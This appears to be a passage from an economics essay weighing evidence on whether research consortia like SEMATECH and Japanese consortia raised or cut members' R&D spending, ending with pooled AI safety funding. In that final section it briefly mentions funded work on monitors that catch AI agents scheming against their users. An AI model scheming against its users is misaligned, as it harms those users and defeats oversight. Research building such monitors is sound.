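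The estimated effect of membership on suppliers' R&D intensity is 1.07 points in the weighted regression (standard error 1.30) and 0.44 points in the unweighted one (standard error 2.29). Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The weighted estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 3.6 points and turns negative after differencing.

The comparison group is partly responsible. Flamm and Wang drew many of its firms from an official industry category that they call a "grab-bag". Their list includes Hi-Rise Recycling Systems, which made recycling equipment for tall buildings, and Cryo-Cell International, which froze and stored human cells. Such firms are a poor guide to what a maker of steppers would have spent on research, much as the makers of single transistors were a poor guide to Intel. Some research may have moved from members to suppliers, but these estimates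 can't establish that.

### The verdict and what followed

Flamm and Wang wrote that SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat, "to the extent that these exercises can be believed". They added that the result did not show what kind of research the consortium did or whether it deserved a subsidy. They also doubted the equation, which assumes that each company's research intensity stays a fixed distance from an industry-wide level that moves from year to year. The data did not fit that assumption well.

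This verdict is fair, although the evidence that research spending fell is stronger for the largest members than for the others. The weighted estimates from the original period are consistently negative and similar in size across comparison groups. Nearly all the other estimates are too imprecise to confirm or contradict them.

Irwin and Klenow do not appear to have published a correction or a reply. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists 83 citations of their article, but the only related work it gives is their own 1994 working paper. There also seems to be no later re-estimate of the effect on members' spending. Flamm's 2009 paper cites the re-analysis for SEMATECH's history and offers no new figure. *Government as Network Catalyst* (2019), another study of SEMATECH, is about cooperation among firms and treats the consortium as a way for government to speed up the industry's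 own organisation.

Irwin and Klenow's original article remains the usual reference. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang 2024), a survey in a leading economics journal, describes reviews of SEMATECH's performance as mixed and cites only Irwin and Klenow in that passage. Flamm and Wang's re-analysis appeared in a National Research Council volume on chip policy rather than a journal, which may be why fewer economists know of it.

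### What newer methods could add

Economists have since become more careful about studies in which only a few firms receive the treatment, which here is SEMATECH membership. Ordinary standard errors can then be far too small. The usual remedy, which allows for correlation between different years at the same firm, also works poorly with only six members because it needs many firms to estimate how much their results vary.

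A permutation test would be more informative. A researcher would pick six firms at random, pretend that they had joined in 1988, estimate the "effect" and repeat this many times. If falls of 1.5 points often appeared among randomly chosen firms, the real estimate would be weak evidence that joining had an effect. There are 462 ways to choose six firms from 11 broad producers, enough for a rough test. Adding the narrower chip makers raises the number to about 2.8 million, but most of those groups would consist largely of small firms, whose research budgets vary differently from those of Texas Instruments or Intel.

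Flamm and Wang let SEMATECH's effect on members' research spending vary over time from 1988 onwards, but they published no estimates for earlier years. A newer study would also estimate the effect for each year before 1988, as a check. SEMATECH could not have changed members' spending before it existed, so a fall that began in 1986 or 1987 would point to another cause, such as recovery from the 1985 slump.

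The departures also need separate treatment, because the regression treats leaving as the exact reverse of joining, apart from the carry-over from the previous year. But LSI Logic and Micron kept what they had learned when they left, and then became part of the comparison group. If SEMATECH kept their research intensity low even after they left, that would lower the level expected of the remaining members and make the consortium's effect look too small.

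One solution is to compare the firms that change status on each date with firms whose status stays the same around that date, and then combine the results. *Do Sales and Use Tax Exemptions Promote Firm Innovation?* applies this design to research spending in American states that introduced tax exemptions at different times. Schubert, Darold and Will (2024), in *Measuring the Causal Economic Effects of Scientific Research*, similarly use the staged opening of a network of Brazilian research institutes. The method would help only a little with SEMATECH, because the members in the sample joined at the same time and only two left during the original period.

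Estimating research spending in dollars, as well as its ratio to sales, could also show whether members cut their budgets or merely sold more chips. But eight founding members are missing from the sample, and no change of method can fix that. An estimate for the whole consortium would require those firms' records.

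## Project returns, share prices and members' own accounts

The regressions cover only six of the founding members, and those firms' accounts do not record what they learned. Other researchers asked what SEMATECH was worth to the firms that paid for it, so they could use evidence from companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. But a consortium can be worth its dues whether it raises or lowers its members' research spending. A member that pays $10 million in dues comes out $8 million ahead if it can drop $18 million of its own tests, and it spends less on research. It gains the same amount if it instead receives new knowledge worth $18 million, but its research spending rises.

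### Returns on finished projects

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, studied a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. They calculated the members' internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which a project's benefits exactly repay its cost.

Suppose a member pays $1 million towards a project that saves it $600,000 after one year and another $720,000 after two. The project's internal rate of return is 20 per cent, because a $1 million bank deposit earning 20 per cent a year would fund withdrawals of the same amounts at the same times. The deposit would grow to $1.2 million after one year. Withdrawing $600,000 would leave $600,000, which would grow to $720,000 by the end of the second year, exactly enough for the second withdrawal.

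Link, Teece and Finan concluded that SEMATECH had advanced important technologies that "could not have been justified on economic grounds" outside a collaboration. If no member would have paid for a project alone, no member had a similar project to cut. For example, if a $14 million test is worth $2 million to each of fourteen firms, none would run it alone. If they split the bill equally, each firm pays $1 million, and its total research spending rises by that amount. Irwin and Klenow's sharing hypothesis assumes instead that members would have done the work themselves.

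The conclusion depends on a judgement about what members would otherwise have done, which nobody could observe. A firm that could not justify the full $14 million test might still have run a rough version for $1.5 million. If it instead paid $1 million towards the joint test, its spending would fall even though the joint project was new.

Finished projects are also a favourable sample, because members paid for the unsuccessful ones too. The table extends the bank-deposit example.

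| What the calculation includes | Cost now | Saved after one year | Saved after two years | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project above | $1 million | $0.60 million | $0.72 million | 20% |
| A project that saves twice as much | $1 million | $1.20 million | $1.44 million | 94% |
| The better project and a failed one | $2 million | $1.20 million | $1.44 million | 20% |
| The same two projects, with the government's matching money | $4 million | $1.20 million | $1.44 million | −23% |

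A study of only the better project would show a return of 94 per cent, although the member earned 20 per cent on everything it paid for. According to GAO, SEMATECH had completed 9 projects by February 1991 and had 54 under way, so early results came from a small part of the programme. Members also had to pay for the Austin factory and the unsuccessful attempt to revive GCA's steppers, and leaving out such costs overstates the return.

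The last row shows why the return to members can differ from the return to the country. In this example, a good investment becomes a loss once public money is counted. The calculation still leaves out any benefit to non-members and chip buyers, which could turn the loss back into a gain. Flamm and Wang point out that Link, Teece and Finan did not try to estimate this wider return or measure the effect on members' own research.

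The benefits are harder to measure than the costs. A company has to estimate what a more reliable machine saved, and the people who know the project best may be the ones who argued for it. Link and Finan (1997), in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, observe that detailed studies of such benefits were rare because consortium managers and member companies expected them to lack rigour and take too much work. Many firms may therefore have paid for joint research without calculating their return.

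After SEMATECH had operated for nearly twenty years, its strategist Randy Goodall told a conference that members were earning 540 per cent a year on their investment and had gained $2 billion in five years, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*. If both figures cover the same years, and the return is profit divided by cost, members were paying only about $63 million a year. They had paid about $100 million a year in the early days, so either the consortium had become much smaller or the calculation left out some costs. The figures also call for caution because Goodall was recommending SEMATECH's model to other industries.

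### Share prices after technical announcements

Investors who misjudge a company lose money, so their reactions may be more reliable than the opinions of people involved in a project. In a 1996 doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas, John Horrigan examined how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results.

An event study compares the change in a company's share price around an announcement with the change expected from the rest of the market's movement. Suppose a company's shares usually rise by 1.2 per cent when the market rises by 1 per cent. If they rise by 2 per cent on the day of an announcement, and the market rises by 1 per cent, the unexplained gain is 0.8 per cent, or $80 million for a company worth $10 billion. Researchers average such gains over many announcements because other news also moves share prices.

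Flamm and Wang report that Horrigan found strong gains for members that built computers or other systems as well as chips, including IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard, AT&T and Rockwell. Members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices, gained little. There was some evidence that non-members gained too.

Competition among chip makers could explain the difference. Suppose better machines cut every chip maker's cost by $1 a chip, and competition then lowers the price by 90 cents. The chip makers keep 10 cents a chip, and the computer makers that buy the chips save 90 cents. A company that makes both chips and computers gains in both ways, but any computer maker could buy the cheaper chips, whether or not it belonged to SEMATECH. Part of what looks like a reward for membership may therefore be a benefit to chip users in general.

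The result is somewhat surprising because the system makers are so large. A $50 million gain would add only 0.1 per cent to the value of a $50 billion company, and ordinary daily price movements would easily hide a change that small. Either investors expected very large benefits, or other news about these companies happened to come out at the same time.

The weak response at Intel, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices also seems to conflict with Irwin and Klenow's estimate, since all three are among the six members in their sample. If those six saved about $290 million a year on research, and investors expected the saving to last, it would have been worth about $2.9 billion to shareholders at a discount rate of 10 per cent. But share prices respond only to news, and investors may have already allowed for the savings when the firms joined. If so, they would have learned little about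 research budgets from a later announcement about a new process.

Horrigan found that non-members' share prices rose, which suggests that investors expected these firms to gain more from the new technology than they would lose to competition. If SEMATECH had only lowered its members' costs, non-members would have faced stronger competitors and their shares should have fallen. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's two-firm model, the gain exceeds the loss only when more than half of a cost saving spills over. Non-members could benefit from such spillovers by buying the improved machines.

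An announcement could also have raised non-members' share prices even if no knowledge reached those firms, for example by convincing investors that the whole industry had better prospects. The ten non-members that GAO interviewed in 1992 reported slight benefits at most. This does not necessarily contradict Horrigan, because the executives described benefits they had already received, while investors were pricing in benefits they expected later. Flamm and Wang call the result consistent with significant spillovers, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

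If non-members did benefit, SEMATECH may have changed their research too. Share prices cannot show whether non-members did more research or less, because investors value a dollar saved on research the same as a dollar earned from a new discovery.

### What members told the auditors

Between October 1990 and March 1991, GAO interviewed seven technical executives from Advanced Micro Devices, Hewlett-Packard, Intel, IBM, LSI Logic, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. GAO chose them to cover different sizes and kinds of company, and because they were available. All seven sat on SEMATECH's technical advisory board, so they were partly judging a programme they had helped to direct.

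The executives' accounts of what their companies had adopted are more useful than their general satisfaction. Four of the seven companies were using SEMATECH's methods for evaluating and improving equipment. One had adopted nearly all the improvements to existing machines because it already owned almost all the models involved. Three executives thought SEMATECH managed projects about as well as their own companies did.

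The members' ratings of individual projects were more mixed. GAO reports that in October 1990 they judged 40 of the 57 active projects to be on schedule or no more than two months late. The other 17 were two to five and a half months late, and the advisory board had ranked ten of them as high priority.

Most of the seven executives thought knowledge travelled best through the engineers on loan to Austin. GAO later interviewed 19 of the 79 who had returned to their companies between June 1990 and May 1991, and 14 of them rated their stay as valuable or very valuable. These engineers had a personal stake in the answer, but several members also told GAO that the contact had revealed they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems.

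Gordon Moore of Intel later told a National Research Council symposium that members' own research had become more efficient, with less repetition and fewer blind alleys. His testimony supports the sharing hypothesis, since members did find duplicated work to remove, but it does not establish that they spent less as a result. A company that no longer has to test a machine can cut its research budget or assign its engineers to other work. GAO's published questions did not cover research budgets.

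The interviews also show that a favourable report may mean little. The seven executives, including LSI Logic's, all said that SEMATECH had improved their companies' operations. About a year later, in January 1992, LSI Logic announced that it was leaving. Its executive may have been right about the improvements, but the company evidently did not think they were worth the dues and the engineers it had to lend.

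Micron and Harris left as well, and Irwin and Klenow report that all three companies objected to the shift towards paying equipment suppliers. According to press reports in February 1994, AT&T's chip business had also given notice that it might leave. These complaints deserve at least as much weight as the praise, because the companies that left acted on them, giving up research for which the government was paying half the cost.

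### Intel's estimate

The best-known figure from a member came from Intel. Irwin and Klenow cite a 1992 magazine article in which Intel put its savings from better yields and more efficient production at $200 million to $300 million, in return for paying SEMATECH about $17 million a year.

The comparison overstates Intel's return, because the savings appear to be a total for several years and the payments are for one year. Payments of $17 million a year from 1988 to 1991 would have come to $68 million. On that basis, Intel saved roughly three to four times what it paid, rather than 12 to 18 times.

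It is harder to decide how much of the improvement to credit to SEMATECH. Yields rise with experience in any chip factory, and American yields had begun to catch up with Japanese ones before most of the equipment projects were finished. To break even, Intel needed SEMATECH to be responsible for only a quarter to a third of the savings. That does not seem implausible for a company that had adopted the consortium's methods, but Intel was not a typical member. It was large enough to spread an improvement over many chips, and the cap on dues kept its payments low relative to its sales.

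Intel's savings were in manufacturing, so they are weak evidence about its research budget. They may help explain why Irwin and Klenow found that members' profits rose by several times as much as their research spending fell. If SEMATECH raised yields as well as removing duplicated research, profits should have risen by more than the research savings.

### Five replies from fourteen companies

Only Irwin and Klenow asked the members directly about their spending. They wrote to all fourteen current and former members and asked whether taking part had raised, lowered or not changed their total research spending, including their payments to SEMATECH. Only five replied. Three said it had made no difference, and two said they could spend less because their research had become more efficient.

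"No difference" here means that companies paid their dues out of an unchanged research budget, so a company that paid $10 million to SEMATECH spent $10 million less on its own research. On this evidence, all five cut their own research, and none reported the rise in total spending that the commitment hypothesis predicts.

The replies can be reconciled with Link, Teece and Finan's conclusion. SEMATECH could have carried out projects that no member would have paid for alone, while members paid their share by giving up other research. The mix of research would then have changed without any increase in the total. Webre suggested something similar in 1987, when he wrote that members might pay for part of the programme by cutting product design.

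The companies' replies are harder to reconcile with the size of Irwin and Klenow's estimate. If five equally weighted companies cut research spending by an average of 1.4 per cent of sales, and three of them made no change, the other two must have cut theirs by an average of 3.5 per cent of sales. That would be more than a quarter of a typical member's research budget. The two may have made smaller cuts, with larger ones among the companies that did not reply. Rising sales may also explain some of the measured fall, because they reduce research spending as a share of sales, and the companies would not have counted that as a cut.

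Nine companies did not answer the poll, and Irwin and Klenow acknowledge that the five that did may not have been typical. Those five could only guess what they would have spent without SEMATECH. A company that habitually sets its research budget at, say, 12 per cent of sales would naturally answer that membership made no difference. The poll is weak evidence against a large rise in spending, and it does not show whether spending fell.

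### Paying without the subsidy

Members' decisions after federal funding ended in 1996 are better evidence of what they thought SEMATECH was worth. According to Flamm and Wang, members kept funding it at levels above their earlier private contributions. At the National Research Council symposium, Flamm called their willingness to do so the best test of whether the companies considered it worthwhile.

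The test was demanding because members' dues now bought less research. With fourteen members paying equal dues and a matching subsidy, a dollar from each had bought $28 of research, so each dollar SEMATECH spent had to be worth about 4 cents to each member to justify the dues. With eleven members paying equal dues and no subsidy, a dollar from each bought only $11 of research, so each dollar spent had to be worth about 9 cents.

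Members also had time to leave after SEMATECH announced in mid-1994 that it would give up its federal grant. A member that gave its two years' notice then could have left by mid-1996, so the companies that stayed after that were not simply waiting for their commitments to expire.

The fact that members kept paying is better evidence that they valued the research than the fact that they paid more. Under the original formula, dues rose with chip sales, so a member whose sales had doubled since 1988 would have owed twice as much, up to the $15 million maximum. If that formula still applied, members could have paid more without valuing the research more.

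The evidence also comes only from companies that chose to stay. Moore told the symposium that essentially no new American chip makers had joined, although the number of American chip makers had grown rapidly. Apparently, many outsiders either thought membership wasn't worth its price or could already get enough of the benefit by buying the improved machines.

A company may also pay to avoid falling behind. If leaving SEMATECH would cost a member $20 million in sales lost to rivals that stayed, it would willingly pay $15 million in dues, even if the consortium did nothing for the industry as a whole. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced the session, thought this fear had mattered at the start. He doubted SEMATECH would have formed without the government, whose involvement made most companies feel they could not risk being left out. If he was right, the members' later willingness to pay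 does not prove that the original subsidy was unnecessary.

Moore told a symposium that the government had made a very good investment, because Intel alone was by then paying more tax every quarter than the roughly $850 million the government had put into SEMATECH. That follows only if Intel owed a good part of its later profits to the consortium, and Intel's success in microprocessors had other causes. Flamm told the same symposium that judging public value would require evidence on research across the whole industry, then questioned whether even that was the right measure.

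In 1992 SEMATECH's officials suggested continuing the federal grant until one of the largest members left because it was not benefiting. The government had set no test for ending the subsidy, so GAO listed this among several possible ones. This test would have continued the grant for as long as the large members valued the consortium, which is when they had most reason to pay for it themselves.

The end of the subsidy does little to show whether SEMATECH raised or cut its members' research spending, because any change would probably have been too small to detect. If SEMATECH's research had been replacing members' own, they should have expanded their own research when the consortium cut its budget. Suppose the budget fell by $50 million, and each dollar of it had been saving a large member 24 to 32 cents, as Irwin and Klenow's estimate implies when measured in dollars. Each of these members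 would then have added $12 million to $16 million a year to its own research, less than half a per cent of the six members' average sales in 1991. The margins of error in Flamm and Wang's estimates for the late 1990s are several times as large.

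## Other econometric studies of joint research, in chips and elsewhere

The evidence on SEMATECH leans towards a cut in members' research spending, but it comes from six companies in one industry. Studies of other joint research disagree about whether it raises or cuts spending. Song (2006), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Cooperative Research in the Semiconductor Industry*, simulated chip makers and found that they spent far less on research when they cooperated than when they worked alone. Studies of Japanese consortia mostly report that members spent more, though that increase is less certain than it first looks.

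### A simulation of chip makers

Song built the model in two stages.

The first stage estimates demand from data on individual products. If a better chip sells well at a higher price, the price difference gives some idea of what buyers will pay for the improvement. With enough such data, an economist can predict how much each firm would sell, and at what profit, if one of them released a better chip. Song also used the data to describe the state of the industry at any moment, meaning how far the technology had advanced and how competitive each firm was.

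The second stage works out how much firms would spend on research. Spending more lowers a firm's profit now but improves its chances of a strong position later. The value of that position depends on what the firm and its rivals will spend from then on, so the model has to be solved for all states together. Song computed research spending and the value of future profits in every state, once with the firms investing jointly in general manufacturing technology and once with each investing for itself. The firms competed for customers in both cases.

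Cooperating firms spent about one fifth as much on research as competing firms. Their profits before research costs were similar, so nearly all of their gain came from lower research spending. Better products arrived less often under cooperation, but buyers still tended to do better, because they sometimes paid more for a chip of the same quality when firms competed in research.

Restraint probably explains part of the fall. Removing duplicated work can't explain all of it, because firms that had only stopped repeating one another's tests could have kept bringing out new products as often as before. As an invented example, suppose a new process would earn a firm $100 million, $80 million of it from customers taken from a rival. Working alone, the firm would pay up to $100 million for the process. Two firms planning together would gain only $20 million between them and would pay no more than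 that. The partners in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model hold back for the same reason when spillovers are small, although in the model customers end up worse off.

Only the demand estimates are based on observed behaviour. Song calculated both levels of research spending by solving the model, so they depend on its assumptions about how research leads to better products and on its assumption that firms choose the budgets that maximise their long-run profits. Song (2011) published a later version under the same title in the *International Economic Review*; the figures here are from the 2006 version.

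The simulated firms cooperate only on manufacturing technology, so their cut of four-fifths is not directly comparable with Irwin and Klenow's much smaller estimates, which cover all research spending. According to Webre's sources, manufacturing made up no more than 10 to 15 per cent of chip makers' research in the 1980s. If members cut that part by four-fifths and left the rest alone, their total research spending would fall by 8 to 12 per cent. Irwin and Klenow's headline estimate, a fall from 12 to 10.6 per cent of sales, is a cut of about 12 per cent. The match may well be a coincidence, but the two results are at least compatible.

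### Japanese consortia and research budgets

Researchers can study many more consortia in Japan, where the government began organising them in 1959. Mariko Sakakibara, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, collected ministry records on 237 that had formed by 1992, with 1,171 member companies.

In *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998), Branstetter and Sakakibara used these records to compare firms' research spending between 1983 and 1989 with the number of consortia each firm belonged to, and concluded that frequent participation raised spending. In *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development* (1999), Sakakibara estimated that each additional consortium raised spending by about 2 per cent.

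That figure depends heavily on how one compares the firms. Suppose one company always spends $200 million a year on research and belongs to six consortia, while another always spends $100 million and belongs to two. Comparing the two would link more consortia with more research, even if joining never changed either budget. In their supplementary tables, Branstetter and Sakakibara give estimates from a method that relies partly on such differences between firms. In these estimates, each extra consortium is associated with 1.4 to 1.9 per cent more research spending. When they compare each firm only with itself, as Irwin and Klenow did, and allow for the general trend, the estimated effect is 0.08 per cent, with a standard error of 0.7.

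The second estimate is the more believable one for this question. Sakakibara, in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, reports that firms with strong research capabilities joined consortia at a higher rate, so a large research budget may come before membership rather than follow from it. Another reason to prefer the second estimate is that research spending was rising in the 1980s, when most of the consortia in the sample began. For a firm with a given amount of capital, it was about 55 per cent higher in 1989 than in 1983. The 95 per cent interval for the stricter estimate runs from −1.3 to 1.5 per cent, which rules out a large change in either direction from joining one more consortium, but not a small rise.

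The gain in research productivity held up somewhat better. Sakakibara's overview reports 4 to 8 per cent more patents for the same research spending with each additional project. When Branstetter and Sakakibara compared each firm with itself over time and allowed for the trend, the gain shrank to 2.3 per cent, with a standard error of 1.2, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If an extra consortium had any effect on these firms, it probably raised their research output per yen rather than their research spending.

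### Members from one industry or from many

An average of this kind could hide large rises in some consortia and large falls in others. Sakakibara suspected that the mix of members made the difference. A consortium of similar firms mostly shares costs, whereas firms from different industries have skills to learn from one another, and learning takes research of its own. Sakakibara's model expresses this as:

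knowledge = own research + share absorbed × share disclosed × partner's research

A firm absorbs a larger share of a partner's research when it does more research of its own. A company with no laboratory working on lenses, for example, can make little use of a partner's discoveries about them. Suppose the partner does $100 million of research and discloses half of it. A firm that spends $20 million on its own research absorbs a fifth of the disclosed research and has knowledge worth $30 million. If spending $30 million would let it absorb two-fifths, its knowledge would be worth $50 million. The extra $10 million of research adds $20 million worth of knowledge, so own research and consortium research are complements in this example. Japanese companies in consortia customarily set up in-house groups to absorb the results.

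In Sakakibara's model, cooperation doesn't always raise research spending. In a numerical example, members' knowledge can range from identical (0) to highly complementary (1). Cooperation raises research spending only when this value is above 0.9, but it lowers production costs when the value is 0.75 or higher. Between 0.75 and 0.9, members spend less on research and still make their products more cheaply.

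To test the idea, Sakakibara followed 155 firms for up to six years before and six years after they joined their first consortium, and compared them with 112 similar firms that had not joined. The data run from 1969 to 1994 and cover 73 consortia. Sakakibara scored each consortium's diversity by its members' main businesses, from 0 if all members belong to one industry to a maximum of 1. The regression compares each firm with its own average and controls for its sales, government subsidy and the year.

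Joining a consortium with a score of 0 was associated with a 34 per cent fall in a member's research spending, and joining one with a score of 1 with a 38 per cent rise. The average consortium scored 0.8, and once the small negative effect of subsidies is included, its members spent about 13 per cent more than they otherwise would have. With an average subsidy, the effect turns from negative to positive at a score of about 0.62. These percentages are rough because Sakakibara treats differences in logarithms as percentage changes. Converted exactly, the fall at a score of 0 is about 29 per cent and the rise at a score of 1 is about 46 per cent.

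The predicted cut in members' spending in single-industry consortia is the result most relevant to SEMATECH, but it is less certain than the finding that spending rises with diversity. The average diversity score was 0.8, so most of the evidence must come from fairly diverse consortia, and the estimate for a score of 0 is close to an extrapolation. When Sakakibara measured diversity by the members' patents instead of their main businesses, spending still tended to rise with diversity, but the estimate for consortia with no diversity, though still negative, was no longer distinguishable from zero.

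I would also expect some of that rise to have happened anyway.

According to Sakakibara's overview, Japanese companies often used consortia to try out a new line of business. A company entering a new field needs more research whether or not it joins a consortium, and it would also favour consortia with members from other industries.

Survey answers give another reason to doubt the size of the effect. Managers estimated that their firms did 38 per cent more research in a consortium's field than they would have done without it. That would raise a firm's total research by 13 per cent only if the field made up about a third of its research, which is a lot for one project at a large company. Either something else was also raising budgets, or the managers' estimate was too low.

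Sakakibara argues that SEMATECH brought together a narrow set of industries, so cost sharing dominated and spending fell. This is plausible, but the diversity score might not rate SEMATECH as narrow. The score is based on members' main businesses, and most of the founders, including IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T, were not mainly chip companies. They joined as chip makers with similar problems to solve, so the score may miss the kind of similarity that matters.

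### Patents and market shares

In their 2002 article, Branstetter and Sakakibara studied what consortia produced rather than what they spent. They examined the government-sponsored consortia formed in Japan between 1980 and 1992, about 145 of which had usable data. Officials at the Japanese patent office matched each consortium's goals to patent classes. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project, and compared them with the patents of similar firms outside it.

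Consortium members patented much more than the comparison firms, but the timing casts doubt on whether the consortia were the cause. After allowing for earlier patenting, members already had about 63 per cent more patents in the year a consortium began, and a project can hardly have produced that many so soon. A stricter comparison, with a separate constant for each firm in each consortium, reduced the estimated gain to about 5 per cent.

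Members' lead also shrank around the sixth to eighth years and then widened again. Many consortia were ending around then, and patents that came directly from joint research often had to go to the consortium. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms held back discoveries until they could patent them in their own names.

Even the 5 per cent may not be purely a gain in productivity. Firms told the researchers that they often ran a parallel programme in-house when a joint project looked commercially promising, and the researchers could not separate that spending out in their data. Some of the extra patents may therefore have come from extra research. If so, consortium research would have complemented members' own research specifically in the cases where the joint work was going well.

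Branstetter and Sakakibara also asked which consortia did best. They measured how similar two firms' technology was by comparing how their patents were spread across fields. If one firm has 30 patents in optics and 40 in chips, and another has 40 and 30, the measure is 0.96; if the second firm has patents only in optics, it is 0.6. Members gained more when their technology was more alike, which they interpret as a sign of larger spillovers. A difference of 0.21 in this measure, typical of the variation between consortia, was associated with about 26 per cent more patents in the strictest version of the analysis. Consortia that did more basic research also did better. Rivalry between members in the same product markets seemed to hurt, but that result disappeared in the stricter tests.

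Spending on a consortium had little measurable connection with its results. Branstetter and Sakakibara conclude that design matters more than resources, though they admit that poor spending data could produce the same pattern.

Later studies of output mostly find that consortia help. Sakakibara's overview describes similar gains among American consortia sponsored by the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program. In a 2018 study of Japanese robot technology, Sébastien Lechevalier, Yukio Ikeda and Junichi Nishimura found that firms' research productivity rose by 13 per cent after the firms took part in cooperative research with the government, according to *Fact of the Week* (2019) from ITIF, a Washington think tank. This figure does not show whether the firms' research budgets grew or shrank.

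Gugler and Siebert (2004), in *Market Power versus Efficiency Effects of Mergers and Research Joint Ventures*, followed 263 chip makers around the world from 1989 to 1999. They found that firms in research joint ventures, which had about three members on average, gained market share, and they take this as evidence that joint research made the firms more efficient. Firms that were already growing may also have been more attractive partners, so Gugler and Siebert tried to allow for this by modelling the choice to cooperate.

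If SEMATECH raised its members' sales in the same way, part of the fall in research intensity that Irwin and Klenow measured would have come from higher sales rather than smaller research budgets.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Setting | Outcome measured | Direction | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Klenow | SEMATECH, 1970–1993 | Research as a share of sales | Down | About 1.4 points | Six members; errors in the published table |
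| Flamm and Wang | SEMATECH, same period | Research as a share of sales | Down if large firms count more; otherwise unclear | 1.2 to 1.5 points, weighted | Few members, wide margins of error |
| Song | Simulated chip makers | Research spending | Down | To about one fifth | Spending computed, not observed |
| Branstetter and Sakakibara, on budgets | Japan, 1983–1989 | Research spending | Up, or no change | 1.4 to 1.9% per consortium; 0.1% within firms | Firms with large budgets may join more |
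| Sakakibara | Japan, 1969–1994 | Research spending | Up on average; down in single-industry consortia | +10 to 13%; −34% | Members may already have been entering new fields |
| Branstetter and Sakakibara, on patents | Japan, consortia formed 1980–1992 | Patents in the consortium's field | Up | About 5% | Parallel in-house research not recorded |
| Lechevalier and colleagues, as reported by ITIF | Japan, robot technology | Research productivity | Up | 13% | No evidence on budgets |
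| Gugler and Siebert | Chip makers worldwide, 1989–1999 | Market share | Up | Distinguishable from zero | Growing firms may attract partners |

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because some studies measure research spending and others measure research output. If a firm cut its research from $100 million to $90 million a year and its patents rose from 100 to 105, one study could correctly report a 10 per cent fall in spending and another a 17 per cent rise in patents per dollar. The studies of patents and productivity are therefore no evidence against a cut in spending by SEMATECH's members. Only Sakakibara's estimate and the looser of Branstetter and Sakakibara's estimates show members spending more.

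Both SEMATECH and the Japanese consortia received public money, so it does not explain the difference in direction, though it could explain some of the difference in size. The government paid 22 per cent of the cost of Japan's VLSI project and half of SEMATECH's. Sakakibara puts the average Japanese subsidy at 54 million yen a year per firm, roughly a quarter of a million dollars, while the Defense Department contributed about $7 million for each SEMATECH member. Larger subsidies went with slightly lower research spending in Japan, so a subsidy on SEMATECH's scale may have replaced more private money. The Japanese data contain too little information on subsidies that large to estimate how much more.

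The complementary-skills explanation has the best support, because Sakakibara compared diverse and uniform consortia within a single country and with a single method. But spending rose most where members' technology differed, while the work on patents found that patenting rose most where it was similar. Both findings rely on the overlap between members' patents, so if both hold, the consortia that raised their members' budgets the most were not the ones that produced the most patents. However, the samples and periods differ, and patents may be a poor measure of what firms learn from a distant industry.

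The effect of joint basic research on members' spending is harder to assess. SEMATECH worked close to production, on machines and tests that its members had been running themselves, so they could cut their own work. A consortium doing more basic research might replace less of its members' work. That reasoning fits the commitment hypothesis, but the Japanese evidence on basic research concerns patents, and none of these studies estimates its effect on spending.

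Another possible reason is that Japanese companies had fewer other ways to get outside knowledge. Large Japanese companies offered lifetime employment, and their researchers seldom moved to a competitor. American engineers changed jobs more often and took knowledge with them, and American firms had closer links with universities. Sakakibara argues in the overview that Japanese firms therefore relied on consortia to exchange information that American firms could get in other ways. Joining may have given a Japanese company access to more new knowledge than it gave an American one, and so more reason to do its own research.

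## What the findings imply for pooled AI safety research

Several AI developers now pay into common funds for AI safety research or share some of their findings by agreement. The two main funds they support had raised about $48 million by late 2026, including money from governments and charities. SEMATECH spent about four times that total every year. Funds this small probably have little effect on what developers spend on their own safety research. A larger pool could lower that spending if it replaced work the developers already did, or raise it if it paid for work they had neglected.

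### What developers pay for together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is an industry non-profit that deals with the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Members' fees fund it, according to its *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists income of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. If the six members split the 2025 sum equally, each paid $500,000.

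Much of the Forum's work consists of expert meetings and guidance on how to test models. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A developer that hears of a weakness from a rival doesn't have to find it itself, so the agreement can reduce duplicated work even though members don't pay each other.

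In 2024, the terms in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* required a company to show that it supported safety research, including evaluations by outsiders, and to help fund the Forum for at least three years. They set no minimum for the company's own safety research, so a member could halve that research and still qualify.

The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which was set up in late 2023 and totals $12 million. The Forum's four founding companies, several charities and the investor Jaan Tallinn paid into it. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists these donors but not how much each gave. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. That leaves at most $2.8 million, which the Forum plans to spend on narrow, urgent projects. As of September 2026, the Forum's news listed no further round.

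The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the outside organisations that received all the money in the second round. They include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that scheme against their users. An earlier grant helped the non-profit SecureBio write 322 questions that test whether a model could help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Any developer's safety team can use the questions.

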